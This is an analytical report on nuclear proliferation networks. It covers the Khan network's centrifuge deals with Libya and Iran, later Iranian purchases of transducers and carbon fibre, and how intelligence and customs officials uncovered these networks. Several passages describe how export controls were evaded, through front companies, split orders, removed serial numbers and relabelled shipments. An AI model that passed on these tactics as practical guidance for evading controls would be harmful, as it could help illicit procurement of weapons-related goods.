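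SCOPE cut the metal into 14 types of component and sent them in four shipments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.5 million. The contract named Gulf Technical Industries, though Griffin says Tahir forged the documents.

The staff thought they were making oil and gas equipment. Tinner took back his drawings whenever they finished a component, and said he was protecting trade secrets. Many also recalled him erasing drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the hard disk and his personnel file. A consultant guarding a client's designs might well have collected drawings too, though Tinner's behavior looks damning in hindsight.

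The police showed photographs of the parts to experts at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute, who found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The experts said they would have needed to see much more of the assembly.

The quantities may have been more revealing. When Italian authorities took five containers of SCOPE parts off a ship bound for Libya in October 2003, they found 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, a matched set for about 2,200 centrifuges if each takes one of each. Albright and Hinderstein credit SCOPE with 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya. That probably refers to the 14 types of component it made out of 100, since 15 per cent of a million parts would be 150,000 and the containers held around 25,400 in all.

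Some of the aluminium that Bikar sold appears to have been controlled, although the police report says that it was not. A June 2002 invoice in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* shows that Bikar also billed Tinner for tubes of a stronger alloy, aluminium 7075, in sizes for P-1 rotors. Such tubes are on the dual-use control lists. Another Malaysian company near SCOPE made Bikar's tubes into rotors. In a statement carried by SpaceWar, Bikar said it had received no information about any nuclear or military use.

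Tinner has since claimed that he falsified some of the centrifuge components. The Institute doubts this, because in March 2002 he was pressing for good quality control and his family was making a lot of money from the work.

### Turkey and South Africa

Two Turkish firms handled the electrical parts. Elektronik Kontrol Aletleri, under Selim Alguadis, and ETI Elektroteknik, under Gunas Jireh, imported motors and aluminium castings from Europe, assembled centrifuge motors and frequency converters, and sent them to Dubai. Alguadis says he did not know the goods were going to Libya. Tahir told the police that Alguadis had known Khan since the 1980s, but that doesn't settle whether Alguadis knew the buyer was Libya.

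The South Africans knew much more. In 1999 Tahir met Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, and offered him a commission to arrange the manufacture of "certain pipe-work systems". Wisser had sold vacuum pumps to Pakistan in the 1980s and had worked for South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme. He brought in Johan Meyer, another veteran of that programme, who owned the engineering firm Tradefin.

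They and a Swiss associate, Daniel Geiges, built the steel system that would feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it off again. It filled 11 forty-foot shipping containers and was worth an estimated $33 million, nearly ten times as much as the SCOPE contract. Meyer later admitted to prosecutors that he knew it was for an enrichment plant. He could hardly have thought otherwise, because engineers have to understand a gas system of this size as a whole, whereas a machinist can make a casing without knowing what will go inside it.

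Some equipment was too specialised for any of these workshops to make, so the network bought it ready-made. A small South Korean firm, De Young Engineering, bought four balancing machines from a leading manufacturer and exported them to Libya in June 2002, probably without the manufacturer's knowledge. The Japanese company Mitutoyo falsified export papers for precision measuring machines. SCOPE bought one of Mitutoyo's machines in late 2001, and inspectors found it in Libya two years later, according to Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*.

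### Why the network had parts made offshore

If Tahir had ordered 10,000 finished centrifuge casings from a German manufacturer, the company would have had a detailed drawing of the part. German export law would have covered the casings, and a licensing officer could have asked why a computer dealer in Dubai wanted them.

SCOPE's suppliers had much less information to judge by. Singapore's trade records would have shown aluminium going to an engineering company in Malaysia, and Britain's would have shown lathes going to the same address. Both descriptions of the buyer would have been accurate but incomplete, since the company existed, owned a factory and used the metal in it. Nobody had to invent an end user until the finished parts left Malaysia, where the law did not control them.

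Malaysia was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its nuclear licensing law did not cover centrifuge components. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They added that if the semi-finished aluminium was a controlled item, Bikar should have reported the sale to the German government.

Turkey and South Africa, however, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership helped the network, because companies in those two countries could import from other members with almost no checks on what they would do with the goods. Neither government enforced its own rules well. Albright and Hinderstein say the network looked for countries with enough industry to make the parts and either weak export law or little knowledge of nuclear technology.

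Offshore manufacture also had drawbacks. The network had to equip a factory, send an engineer to run it and route everything through Dubai. It had to find a workshop willing and able to make each part, including the one that was hardest to make.

### What Libya could operate by 2003

| What Libya wanted | What it had by December 2003 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 P-2 centrifuges | Two used test machines and a large stock of parts, but no rotors |
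| P-1 centrifuges to learn on | 20 complete machines, and parts for 200 more without rotors or magnets |
| System for feeding and withdrawing gas | Nothing; it was still in South Africa |
| 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes |
| A workshop to make parts | Precision machine tools, mostly from Europe |

No one in the network managed to produce the P-2 rotor. Tradefin tried, and ordered a suitable Spanish lathe through Gulf Technical Industries in late 2000, but gave up the job either because of the price or because it could not get maraging steel. It returned the lathe in December 2001, and inspectors found it in Libya in 2004.

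The network considered making the rotors, the most difficult part of the order, in Dubai, Turkey or Malaysia. It then settled on Libya, although Libya had come to the network because it could not make such things. The new workshop at Janzour, code-named Project Machine Shop 1001, was to make them. According to Tahir, Griffin sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for lathe courses, and Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, failed to get pipes for the workshop from South Africa even though Libya had already paid for them.

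Libya got some P-1s to spin. It told inspectors that it had successfully tested a single machine by October 2000 and then begun installing cascades, or linked groups, of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. The 20 finished machines were too few to fill even the two smaller cascades. Libya says it never put uranium into any of the machines.

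The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that in January of that year inspectors found the P-2 parts still in unopened boxes. Foreign experts had trained Libyan staff in welding, gas handling and computer-controlled machining, but Libya said they had received no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. Libya also could not make its own uranium hexafluoride.

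Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could still have assembled the plant in about four or five years if the network had stayed hidden. Their estimate assumes that someone would have solved the rotor problem, which the network had tried and failed to solve for about three years.

### A hub or a dispersed network

Scholars disagree about what held the network together, which affects how a government might break up a similar one. Tahir told the Malaysian police that it was a loose network with no head or deputy head. He had an interest in saying so, because it meant that nobody, including him, was in charge. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* also rejects the idea of a hierarchy, and describes at least 30 companies and middlemen who sometimes worked with Khan and sometimes without him.

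Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argued that nuclear and missile networks were shaped like a star, with a state such as Pakistan, rather than a person like Tahir, as the hub. He was disagreeing with analysts who believed that decentralised networks had left only aggressive export controls or regime change as ways to stop a determined state. His argument rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a job and cannot easily write down. Iran, North Korea and Libya lacked it, and outside help had not significantly shortened their programmes. Because they still depended on whoever had the skill, Montgomery recommended targeting the hubs.

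Justin Hastings, writing in 2012, looked instead at the resources available to a network's coordinators. Stephanie Lieggi's *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, a reply to him, sets out his reasoning. When Khan's people were buying for Pakistan, they could use diplomats and state transport, and goods went fairly directly from the seller to Pakistan. For the Libyan order they had to rely on commercial shipping and other countries' ports, so goods took roundabout routes through a few chokepoints. Hastings therefore wanted to bring the transshipment countries into the control system. Lieggi agrees with that advice but doubts his explanation. She argues that the technology a buyer wants matters more than state backing, and points out that other Pakistani brokers kept using commercial carriers and Dubai after Khan's network collapsed.

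The Libyan case suggests that the network spread its manufacturing widely but relied on a few people for coordination. Tahir could replace a workshop. He moved the aluminium work from Turkey to Malaysia before it started, and by his own account he got a consignment of Turkish electrical equipment to Libya two weeks after the Italian seizure. But the IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, and most of the goods went through Dubai. The police believed that, at the Malaysian end, only Tahir and Tinner knew about the arrangements for Libya. Losing either Khan or Tahir would probably have damaged the network far more than losing SCOPE. The case doesn't provide a clean test of this, because Libya renounced its programme in December 2003, before Pakistan arrested Khan.

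The designs are the strongest reason to think that such a network could form again. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and easy to copy. Albright and Hinderstein fear that these files could become the core of another network. Montgomery's point about tacit knowledge raises some doubt, since Libya had the complete P-2 drawings on a disk but no one who could make the rotor.

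## How Iran moved from buying a package to buying parts

Like Libya, Iran began with the Khan network's drawings and could not turn them into working machines. Unlike Libya, it then spent more than a decade learning to make centrifuges in its own workshops. After that, it bought mostly raw materials and the few parts it still could not make.

### Drawings and parts from the Khan network

Iran began looking for centrifuge technology in 1985 by searching published technical papers. In February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) wrote confidentially to the prime minister about acquiring the technology, and the prime minister endorsed the plan within a week, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007).

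In 1987, a middleman made Iran a one-page handwritten offer. Iran says it took only drawings, specifications and some components of two disassembled P-1 centrifuges. It told the IAEA (2005) that it had bought several of the other items listed directly from other suppliers. If that is true, Iran was already turning down part of the package in 1987. Iran says it then assigned only three researchers to the project until 1993.

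In a second, larger deal, the network delivered parts for 500 P-1s in two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, along with what seems to have been a duplicate set of the drawings. Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Iran says the network approached it first, but the IAEA could not confirm this.

Many of the parts were of poor quality. In 1997 the network had to replace the bellows, the thin flexible joints between sections of a rotor. It also gave Iran P-2 drawings to make up for the bad P-1 components. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) lists 13 official meetings between Iran and the network from 1994 to 1999, and AEOI staff used the contact to ask technical questions. Throughout those years the staff had trouble making components and building P-1s that ran reliably. They first put uranium gas into a centrifuge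 in 1999, twelve years after Iran bought the P-1 drawings.

In 2001 Iran started building a plant at Natanz for more than 50,000 P-1s. The 500 sets of parts from the network would have filled 1 per cent of it.

Much of this history comes from Iran, which changed its story several times. Until August 2003 it said the work had begun in 1997 and relied on open literature and computer modelling. IAEA specialists who saw Natanz concluded that this was impossible. The later version is more credible because the inspectors checked it against interviews with network members and the agency's own information about purchases.

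### Making most of the machine at home

Most of the workshops that made Iran's centrifuge parts belonged to military industrial organisations. In the late 1990s Iran increased its foreign purchases to supply them, buying vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminium.

The AEOI hired a private company in Tehran to work on the P-2 in 2002. The company's owner decided that Iran could not make the maraging steel rotor with its bellows, so he designed a shorter rotor out of carbon-fibre composite and made seven of them. *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)* (DeLozier and Henderson, 2018) gives a different reason for Iran's later use of carbon fibre, that sanctions had cut off its maraging steel. Both reasons may have mattered, and the new design changed what Iran had to buy.

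The owner told inspectors that he had obtained all his raw materials and minor items in Iran, except for bearings, oils and magnets.

| What Iran still bought | Why | A documented purchase or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel and high-strength aluminium | Raw material for P-1 parts | Bought abroad in the late 1990s |
| Ring magnets | Iran had no adequate source at home | 150 obtained for the P-2; suppliers cancelled orders for tens of thousands |
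| High-strength carbon fibre | Iranian industry could make only lower grades | 1,106 kg seized in Bahrain in 2010 |
| Vacuum valves and leak detectors | Keeping air out of the centrifuges and pipes | Sought or bought through China between 2005 and 2011 |
| Pressure transducers | Very hard to make, with few manufacturers in the world | 1,185 delivered between 2009 and 2011 |

A pressure transducer measures gas pressure and converts it to an electrical signal. A centrifuge plant needs transducers that work at very low pressures and resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride. In *Illicit Trade Networks*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) estimate that Iran used about 20 in each cascade, or about 360 for a block of 3,000 centrifuges. An order for 100 could equip five cascades and still pass as an order from a factory making solar cells or computer chips.

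Attempts to buy magnets were harder to hide. In late 2011 an Iranian company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, used a Chinese commercial website to look for 100,000 ring magnets, enough for 50,000 centrifuges. Their dimensions matched those of the magnets in the IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1. The Institute for Science and International Security obtained a copy of the enquiry and published an analysis of it. Making rotors and casings at home meant that Iran no longer had to buy them finished, but it still had to import huge numbers of any part that every centrifuge needed and that it could not make itself.

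Iranian buyers could also divide a large order among several companies. *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes a US indictment over electronics, some of it allegedly suitable for roadside bombs. Four trading companies in Dubai that shared an address and two managers placed most of the orders, which made each company look like a smaller customer. The goods were not nuclear, and the account rests on allegations. The centrifuge programme used a similar method to buy pressure transducers.

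### The pressure-transducer orders

In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied vacuum equipment to Iran's enrichment plants, requested 790 pressure transducers from Seyed Jamili, a local trader who ran Nicaro Engineering. Eyvaz had been buying in England but no longer could. Its enquiry did not name the gas involved, but a specialist would probably have guessed the use from its references to a highly corrosive gas and to hydrofluoric acid, which forms when uranium hexafluoride meets water.

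Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman who had been supplying him since 2005. They wanted devices from MKS Instruments of Massachusetts, which needed a US licence to send them to China and could not send them to Iran at all.

Cheng first tried the MKS office in Shanghai and told the staff that his customer was in Singapore. When they asked who the customer was, he said that was a commercial secret, and they refused to deal with him. He then got the name of the company's Shanghai agent, Wang Ping, through a friend at an electronics factory.

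Wang was nervous too, because MKS could tell from a device's serial number which agent had sold it, and a bank record would link his company to Cheng's. Cheng attributed his success with Wang to meeting "A PERSON WHO LOVES MONEY TOO MUCH". In an email to Jamili, he described the terms that won Wang over. Cheng would remove the serial numbers if the customer agreed, pay into the account of a company owned by Wang's relative, and ship from Hong Kong instead of Shanghai.

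Wang was already part of a scheme run by Qiang Hu, the sales manager of MKS Shanghai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) sets out two ways in which prosecutors believed Hu's group had misused export licences since 2007:

- MKS usually obtained a licence to sell one customer a fixed number of devices over about two years. Hu's group ordered extra devices under a real customer's licence and delivered them to someone else. According to Export Law Blog, they chose licences with unused quantities.
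- They also had headquarters apply for licences in the name of a front company. One of Wang's, Racy System Integration, supposedly needed the transducers to make medical plasma cleaning systems.

For Cheng's orders, the group used the details of two real MKS customers and of two companies that Wang had created, Racy and Wang Chao International Trade, so American licensing officers saw Chinese buyers with plausible uses. MKS Shanghai kept two sets of accounts and showed the false set to visiting auditors from headquarters.

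The Iranian purchasing office wanted the devices in lots of 50 to 150 because it feared a bigger order would attract American attention. Hu's group was comfortable asking MKS headquarters for up to 200 at a time. Even the smaller lots might have failed in Europe. Albright and colleagues report that by 2008 or 2009, any enquiry there for more than 50 would prompt questions from companies and governments. MKS headquarters had less reason to question the requests because they came from its own subsidiary.

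The devices went from Massachusetts to Shanghai, where Cheng inspected them and removed the serial numbers. He then repacked them in small plain boxes in Hong Kong and sent them by courier to more than one address in Tehran. In their messages, he and Jamili called them "caterpillar parts" and later "electronic current indicators".

Removing the serial numbers made the Iranian customer worry in April 2011 that the devices were not really American. Cheng, who had been sending photographs of them in their original cartons, had to reassure Jamili.

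The secrecy also raised the price. Iran paid about $1,800 per device, while MKS's legitimate customers paid roughly $1,000 to $1,200. Cheng complained of making only 2 per cent.

Four shipments in 2009 brought Iran 185 transducers. Seven more between the spring of 2010 and the spring of 2011 brought another 1,000, with 200 and 300 in the last two. By early 2012, Iran had installed 58 cascades at its two main enrichment plants. At 20 transducers each, the cascades would have needed 1,160, so Cheng's 1,185 would have been enough if none broke. The figure of 20 is an informed guess based partly on photographs of a pilot cascade and on Pakistani drawings.

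### How the transducer scheme ended

Cheng and Jamili had hoped to sell 3,000. In June 2011 Jamili reported that the customer had a six-month supply in its warehouse and would not order another 1,000. Cheng urged him to warn the customer by fax that exporting to Iran was getting harder, but no new order came.

US agents arrested Hu in May 2012, while he was in Massachusetts on business, which cut off Cheng's supply. Albright and colleagues do not say what first led investigators to him. They think one of the few signs visible to export officials was an unusual rise in the number of transducers going to Shanghai, but this could also have meant the office was selling well.

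British police arrested Cheng at the request of the United States in February 2014, when he came to Britain for a football match. The FBI recovered messages from his computer and prosecutors obtained more with search warrants, for a total of tens of thousands of emails and chat messages from 2006 to 2013. The chats showed that Cheng knew he was supplying Kalaye Electric, the company behind Iran's centrifuge plants. He had looked the company up online and found a page linking it to weapons.

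*Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, reports that when Cheng pleaded guilty in December 2015, he admitted exporting only the 185 devices from 2009. The larger total of 1,185 came out at his sentencing on 27 January 2016, according to the same office's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. Judge Patti Saris sentenced him to nine years in prison, the longest US sentence for export violations up to then, according to ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. ICE put the number of devices at nearly 2,000, but the shipping records support 1,185.

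Hu received a 34-month prison sentence. Jamili never stood trial, because the United States dropped the charges against him in January 2016 as part of an agreement that freed American prisoners in Iran. Prosecutors did not treat MKS as a suspect.

Much about the case probably remains undiscovered. Hu admitted that his group had sold thousands of transducers to unauthorised buyers, and no one has published a full list of these sales. Some of the transducers may have gone to Iran before Cheng's first order, or to other countries' centrifuge programmes.

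### Carbon fibre

A buyer can stockpile transducers, but raw carbon fibre lasts only one to five years, and five only with careful storage, so Iran had to keep buying more fibre. Few companies make the high-strength grades, though many distributors resell them.

One group of buyers appears in two US indictments, from 2012 and 2013. Hamid Reza Hashemi and Ali Reza Shokri ran a composites company in Tehran. They bought fibre from an American dealer through Murat Taskiran, a Turkish broker, and an unnamed trader with businesses in Europe. The dealer apparently did not know it was for Iran.

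Their 2008 shipment went through Europe and Dubai and seems to have reached Tehran. Taskiran told the European trader that the Iranian company would use the fibre for natural-gas tanks. In 2009 Hashemi ordered another 1,500 kilograms. The shipment had grown to 3,095 kilograms by the time it left for the United Kingdom, and British authorities seized it.

In 2013 Shokri signed contracts for five tonnes of one grade of carbon fibre and thousands of kilograms of two others, to be shipped through Georgia. The European trader said he had relabelled the carbon fibre as "acrylic", which needs no export licence. According to Albright and colleagues, this fibre appears to have reached Iran. Bodetti (2019), in *An Iranian Plot to Acquire Carbon Fiber*, finds it unclear whether it ever left the United States. The dates support Bodetti's caution. On 26 June the trader promised that the fibre would leave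 in about ten days, and on 11 July a grand jury indicted Shokri and two others, citing their internet calls. American investigators must have learned of the deal very quickly, and may have been following it as it happened.

Hashemi and Behzad Pourghannad, who had guaranteed payments for the group, each received 46 months in prison. At Pourghannad's sentencing in 2019, prosecutors argued that Iran had intended some of the fibre for centrifuge rotors and missile nose cones. They described Shokri as a member of the Revolutionary Guards who bought for a unit supporting both programmes. Hashemi had named Iran's liquid-fuel missile maker as one of the organisations that sought his services. No published figure shows how much of the fibre went to the centrifuge programme rather than to missiles.

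In November 2010, Bahraini customs officers acting on an intelligence tip opened an air shipment on a separate route, from China to the Iranian city of Shiraz, and seized 28 packages of carbon fibre. The importer's address was that of Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, the company that sought 100,000 magnets a year later. The fibre alone could have been for missiles or aircraft, but together with the attempt to buy magnets it pointed much more clearly to centrifuges.

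### Iranian buying from 2024 to 2026

Long before the recent fighting, sanctions had changed where Iran bought. They pushed Eyvaz to buy from China instead of England, and raised the prices it paid there. DeLozier and Henderson warn that pressing Iran's European networks too hard may send them to China or Russia, where they are harder for Western agencies to watch. Iran also kept buying outside the approved channel that the 2015 nuclear deal created. The United Arab Emirates seized four such shipments of dual-use goods in 2016 and 2017.

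In 2024 the centrifuge programme still had foreign suppliers or brokers, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Multiple Procurement Networks Supporting Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Programs* (2024). That March the department imposed sanctions on an Iranian company, Pishro Mobtaker Peyvand, for buying resin, hardener and accelerator for the Iran Centrifuge Technology Company (TESA). Pishro Mobtaker Peyvand had also bought resin for Kalaye Electric. Another buyer, Hidayet Kanoglu, obtained resin and hardener through a composites firm for eventual use by TESA.

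Manufacturers use resin and hardener to bind carbon fibre into a solid part. Both are more ordinary products than the fibre, and a resin seller may not know that the customer is a centrifuge programme. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury gave no quantities and did not have to prove its case in court.

The same announcement covered two other networks, which bought for military customers. One, run from Germany, obtained resin for the Revolutionary Guards' missile programme through companies in Oman and Turkey. The other bought carbon fibre in Turkey for the defence ministry. The materials used by different programmes overlap so much that the product alone does not reveal which one a purchase was for.

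Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and fought another war with Iran in 2026. There is evidence that Iran kept buying missile goods. The sanctions-data company Kharon studied a group of food traders and other firms that had allegedly obtained hundreds of tonnes of propellant ingredients. The US Treasury began sanctioning the group in November 2025. Two weeks later, one of the group's leaders, Vahid Qayumi, transferred a Turkish trading company to someone with the same surname. In February 2026, an Iranian company that he chairs received more cotton linter, a fibre used to make rocket propellant.

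Kharon found nearly a dozen other companies in the group that had escaped sanctions and still appeared to be operating. Much of the evidence comes from company registers and social media posts. It is stronger evidence that the companies stayed in business than of where their goods went, because cotton linter also has civilian uses.

None of this shows that Iran has kept buying for its centrifuge programme. Kharon notes that a former executive of one of Qayumi's firms heads an Iranian company specialising in computer-controlled machine tools, which can make centrifuge parts as well as rocket casings, but reports no sale to the centrifuge programme. The 2024 sanctions came before the strikes, so they cannot show whether such buying continued afterwards.

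The strikes could have either reduced or increased Iran's nuclear buying. A plant with no working cascades needs no replacement transducers. But if Iran tries to rebuild, it will need fresh carbon fibre, because any it stored before 2021 should by now be too old to use. And if the bombing destroyed workshops as well as centrifuges, Iran would have to replace machine tools or buy finished parts, and its orders would become larger and easier to recognise.

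## How the three networks were discovered

Western officials had reasons to suspect each of the three networks years before anyone broke it up. The earliest warning came from a Dutch photographer in 1975, the year Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts in Europe, but A.Q. Khan went on buying and selling for another 28 years.

### Frits Veerman's warnings about Khan

Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked on Urenco's centrifuges and had employed Khan since 1972. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman called FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When the call seemed to have no effect, he called her again. In *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on whether the state had wronged Veerman, the Dutch Interior Ministry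 accepts that he made both calls but says it could not establish whether he named Khan.

Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he took copied centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. In September 1976, when it was clear he was not coming back, the parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting, which an officer of the Dutch security service, the BVD, also attended. Veerman set out his suspicions in detail.

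In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret equipment. He later told the BVD that a director had asked him for the letter several times and said it would be better to burn it than to let the police have it. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The BVD did not collect Khan's letters from him until July 1979. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers has since found it likely that Veerman's dismissal was connected with his warnings.

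It is less clear whether the authorities knew enough to stop Khan from leaving. Veerman told police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan still worked for them, but a 1979 government inquiry dated the warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left. The criminal file, which might have settled the matter, has disappeared.

The Dutch had other grounds for suspicion. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his work. Khan lost his enrichment duties in October 1975, according to Laufer. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, who had been economics minister at the time, told Dutch radio in 2005 that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could follow him and learn more. The US State Department would not discuss the claim,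 according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

Lubbers dated the first request to 1975, while Laufer dates two such requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. A request in 1975 would explain why nobody stopped Khan from leaving with the blueprints, whereas a later one would explain only why the Dutch were slow to prosecute him. The Dutch opened an investigation in 1979, and a court convicted him in his absence in 1983. Two years later, an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

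The Dutch government also told the public less than it knew about what Khan could have taken. A secret report of July 1979 noted his access to the 4-M, a newer centrifuge then under development. The public version, sent to parliament in March 1980, did not mention the 4-M, according to *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign against the arms trade.

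### Informants inside Matrix Churchill

British intelligence had informants at the Coventry toolmaker from 1987, the year Iraq bought it. The informants reported that its machines were going to Nassr and another state enterprise, Hutteen, to make arms. Papers that Gonzalez put into the Congressional Record in January 1993 show what British officials did with this information over the next three years.

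At first ministers let the exports go ahead to protect the informants. In 1988 officials put off deciding on further applications, because an outright ban would have suggested that someone inside the company was talking. In January 1989 a defence ministry analyst found independent evidence in another company's application to sell Nassr a machine for moulding missile parts. He thought the government could now refuse Matrix Churchill's licences without exposing anyone.

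The Foreign Office recommended approving the three applications anyway, which were worth about £5.4 million. Officials argued that the lathes had many civilian uses and that Iraq needed to rebuild after its war with Iran. They also feared that a refusal could force Matrix Churchill to close, which would end British access to the procurement network run by its chairman, Safa al Habobi. By 1989, protecting the informants had come to include keeping their employer in business as well as hiding what they had said.

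The informants had their own reasons to want the trade to continue. One, who had remortgaged his house to buy shares in the toolmaker, told his handler that revoking the licences would cost British companies £60 million and eliminate 1,500 jobs.

By early 1989 officials knew that another part of Habobi's network had tried to buy magnets for centrifuges. They concluded that Matrix Churchill did not appear to be involved, but that year its workshop was making hundreds of centrifuge components from Iraqi drawings. The government missed this work even though it had kept the company open partly to learn about Iraq's nuclear buying.

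Customs officers visited the company in June 1990, after West German authorities told them in March and May that its machines were going to Iraqi arms factories. On the day planned for the visit, the trade secretary warned the prime minister that enquiries could damage relations with Iraq, where Britain's export credit agency had $1 billion at risk. The investigation had not stopped the trade by August, when the UN embargo ended it.

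In February 1991 Customs charged Paul Henderson, the managing director, and two colleagues with export offences, although Henderson had been one of the informants. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, conceded in court that toolmakers might have left a meeting with him believing that licence applications need not state the true use.

The prime minister then asked a judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. According to Hansard (1996), the record of British parliamentary debates, Scott took evidence from 268 witnesses. Oxford University Press's *The Scott Report* recounts how three junior ministers had relaxed the policy on defence exports to Iraq after 1988 without telling Parliament. But Scott found that William Waldegrave, the Foreign Office minister who let the Matrix Churchill applications through, would not have done so had he known the true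 state of the intelligence. The Cabinet Office's *Improvements in Intelligence Handling* (1996) acknowledges Scott's finding of "systemic failures" in how departments handled intelligence.

HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) reports that in October 1989 investigators saw an intelligence report about the exports they would later prosecute, but did not grasp its significance. They destroyed it as a matter of routine in May 1990 and forgot about it. Henderson also gave his intelligence contact a bundle of blueprints in October 1989 and described an Iraqi project to make rocket parts in March 1990, but nobody connected the blueprints with the project. Customs had a failed prosecution to defend, but admitting that it had destroyed and forgotten the report was hardly in its interest.

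### The trigger devices seized in 1990

In 1988 Euromac, a trading company in London, asked CSI Technologies, a small Californian manufacturer, for capacitors that could set off a nuclear weapon's detonators. CSI reported the enquiry to US Customs. An agent then joined the negotiations, posing as a CSI employee named "Dan Saunders", and the US and British governments let the order proceed until British customs officers seized the goods at Heathrow on 28 March 1990.

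The IAEA (1990) circulated a statement at Iraq's request, in which Iraq said it had ordered 85 capacitors for $10,500 to power a laser at the University of Technology in Baghdad, and had supplied an end-user statement. The buyer was a state enterprise called Al Qaqaa. The attached correspondence between Iraq and CSI makes the laser story harder to believe. The capacitors had to meet military standards for humidity, shock and vibration, even though a laboratory laser normally stays indoors. Forty of them were for a "single shot application", but such a laser normally fires many times.

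In January 1990 the agent also offered Al Qaqaa high-speed switches and neutron generators, and asked for a delivery address in the United States. Al Qaqaa replied that it would buy anything further through ordinary formalities. Iraq accused the Americans of trying to frame it, and the correspondence does show the agent pushing goods on a buyer that would not commit. But the Iraqis supplied the capacitor specifications, which they had settled with CSI in September 1989, months before those offers.

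American officials later used a similar method against a buyer for Pakistan. Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* describes how Asher Karni, an Israeli living in South Africa, obtained 66 spark gaps, which can detonate nuclear weapons, from an American manufacturer. Officials heard about the order and persuaded the manufacturer to disable the spark gaps before shipping them. Karni sent them on to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates, and officials arrested him in January 2004 when he flew to the United States.

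Both operations depended on officials hearing of the order before delivery. British officials had no such warning in the late 1970s, when Pakistan bought inverters, also called frequency converters, to drive centrifuge motors from the British operations of the American company Emerson Electric. *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023), an archive's description of a Foreign Office file, cites a New York Times report that dates the British discovery to 1977. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011), a collection of declassified cables, dates it to some months before November 1978. In either case, officials took the problem seriously too late to stop a shipment.

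Inverters were not on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, so Britain banned their export and asked other governments to do the same. The United States began making its own diplomatic protests, about 300 over three years. Some governments were slow to help. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such plans and said his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment there. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked. American officials hoped at least to delay the programme and make it more expensive.

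### The Tinners and the BBC China

Albright and Hinderstein write that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the Khan network by 2000. One American source was Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who supervised production at the SCOPE factory in Malaysia. German authorities arrested him in October 2004, and in 2009 he told Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA about the parts for Libya. His father and brother also cooperated with the agency. The Swiss government destroyed many of the files in their case, and in 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three under a plea agreement.

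It is unclear exactly when the CIA recruited Urs Tinner, so his conduct at the factory is hard to interpret. In 2002 he was pressing for good quality control. A loyal member of the network would have done this, but an informant protecting his cover might have too.

In August 2003 SCOPE's last shipment left Malaysia in five containers. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarises a New York Times story, satellites followed it to Dubai. There the network relabelled the parts "used machinery" and loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Tripoli.

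The ship passed through the Suez Canal and made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 4 October. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that American and Italian officials reportedly gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks took the containers to an unmarked warehouse. They held SCOPE's casings, pumps and rings. Laufer describes these as components for 1,000 centrifuges, although the 2,208 casings point to more than twice that number.

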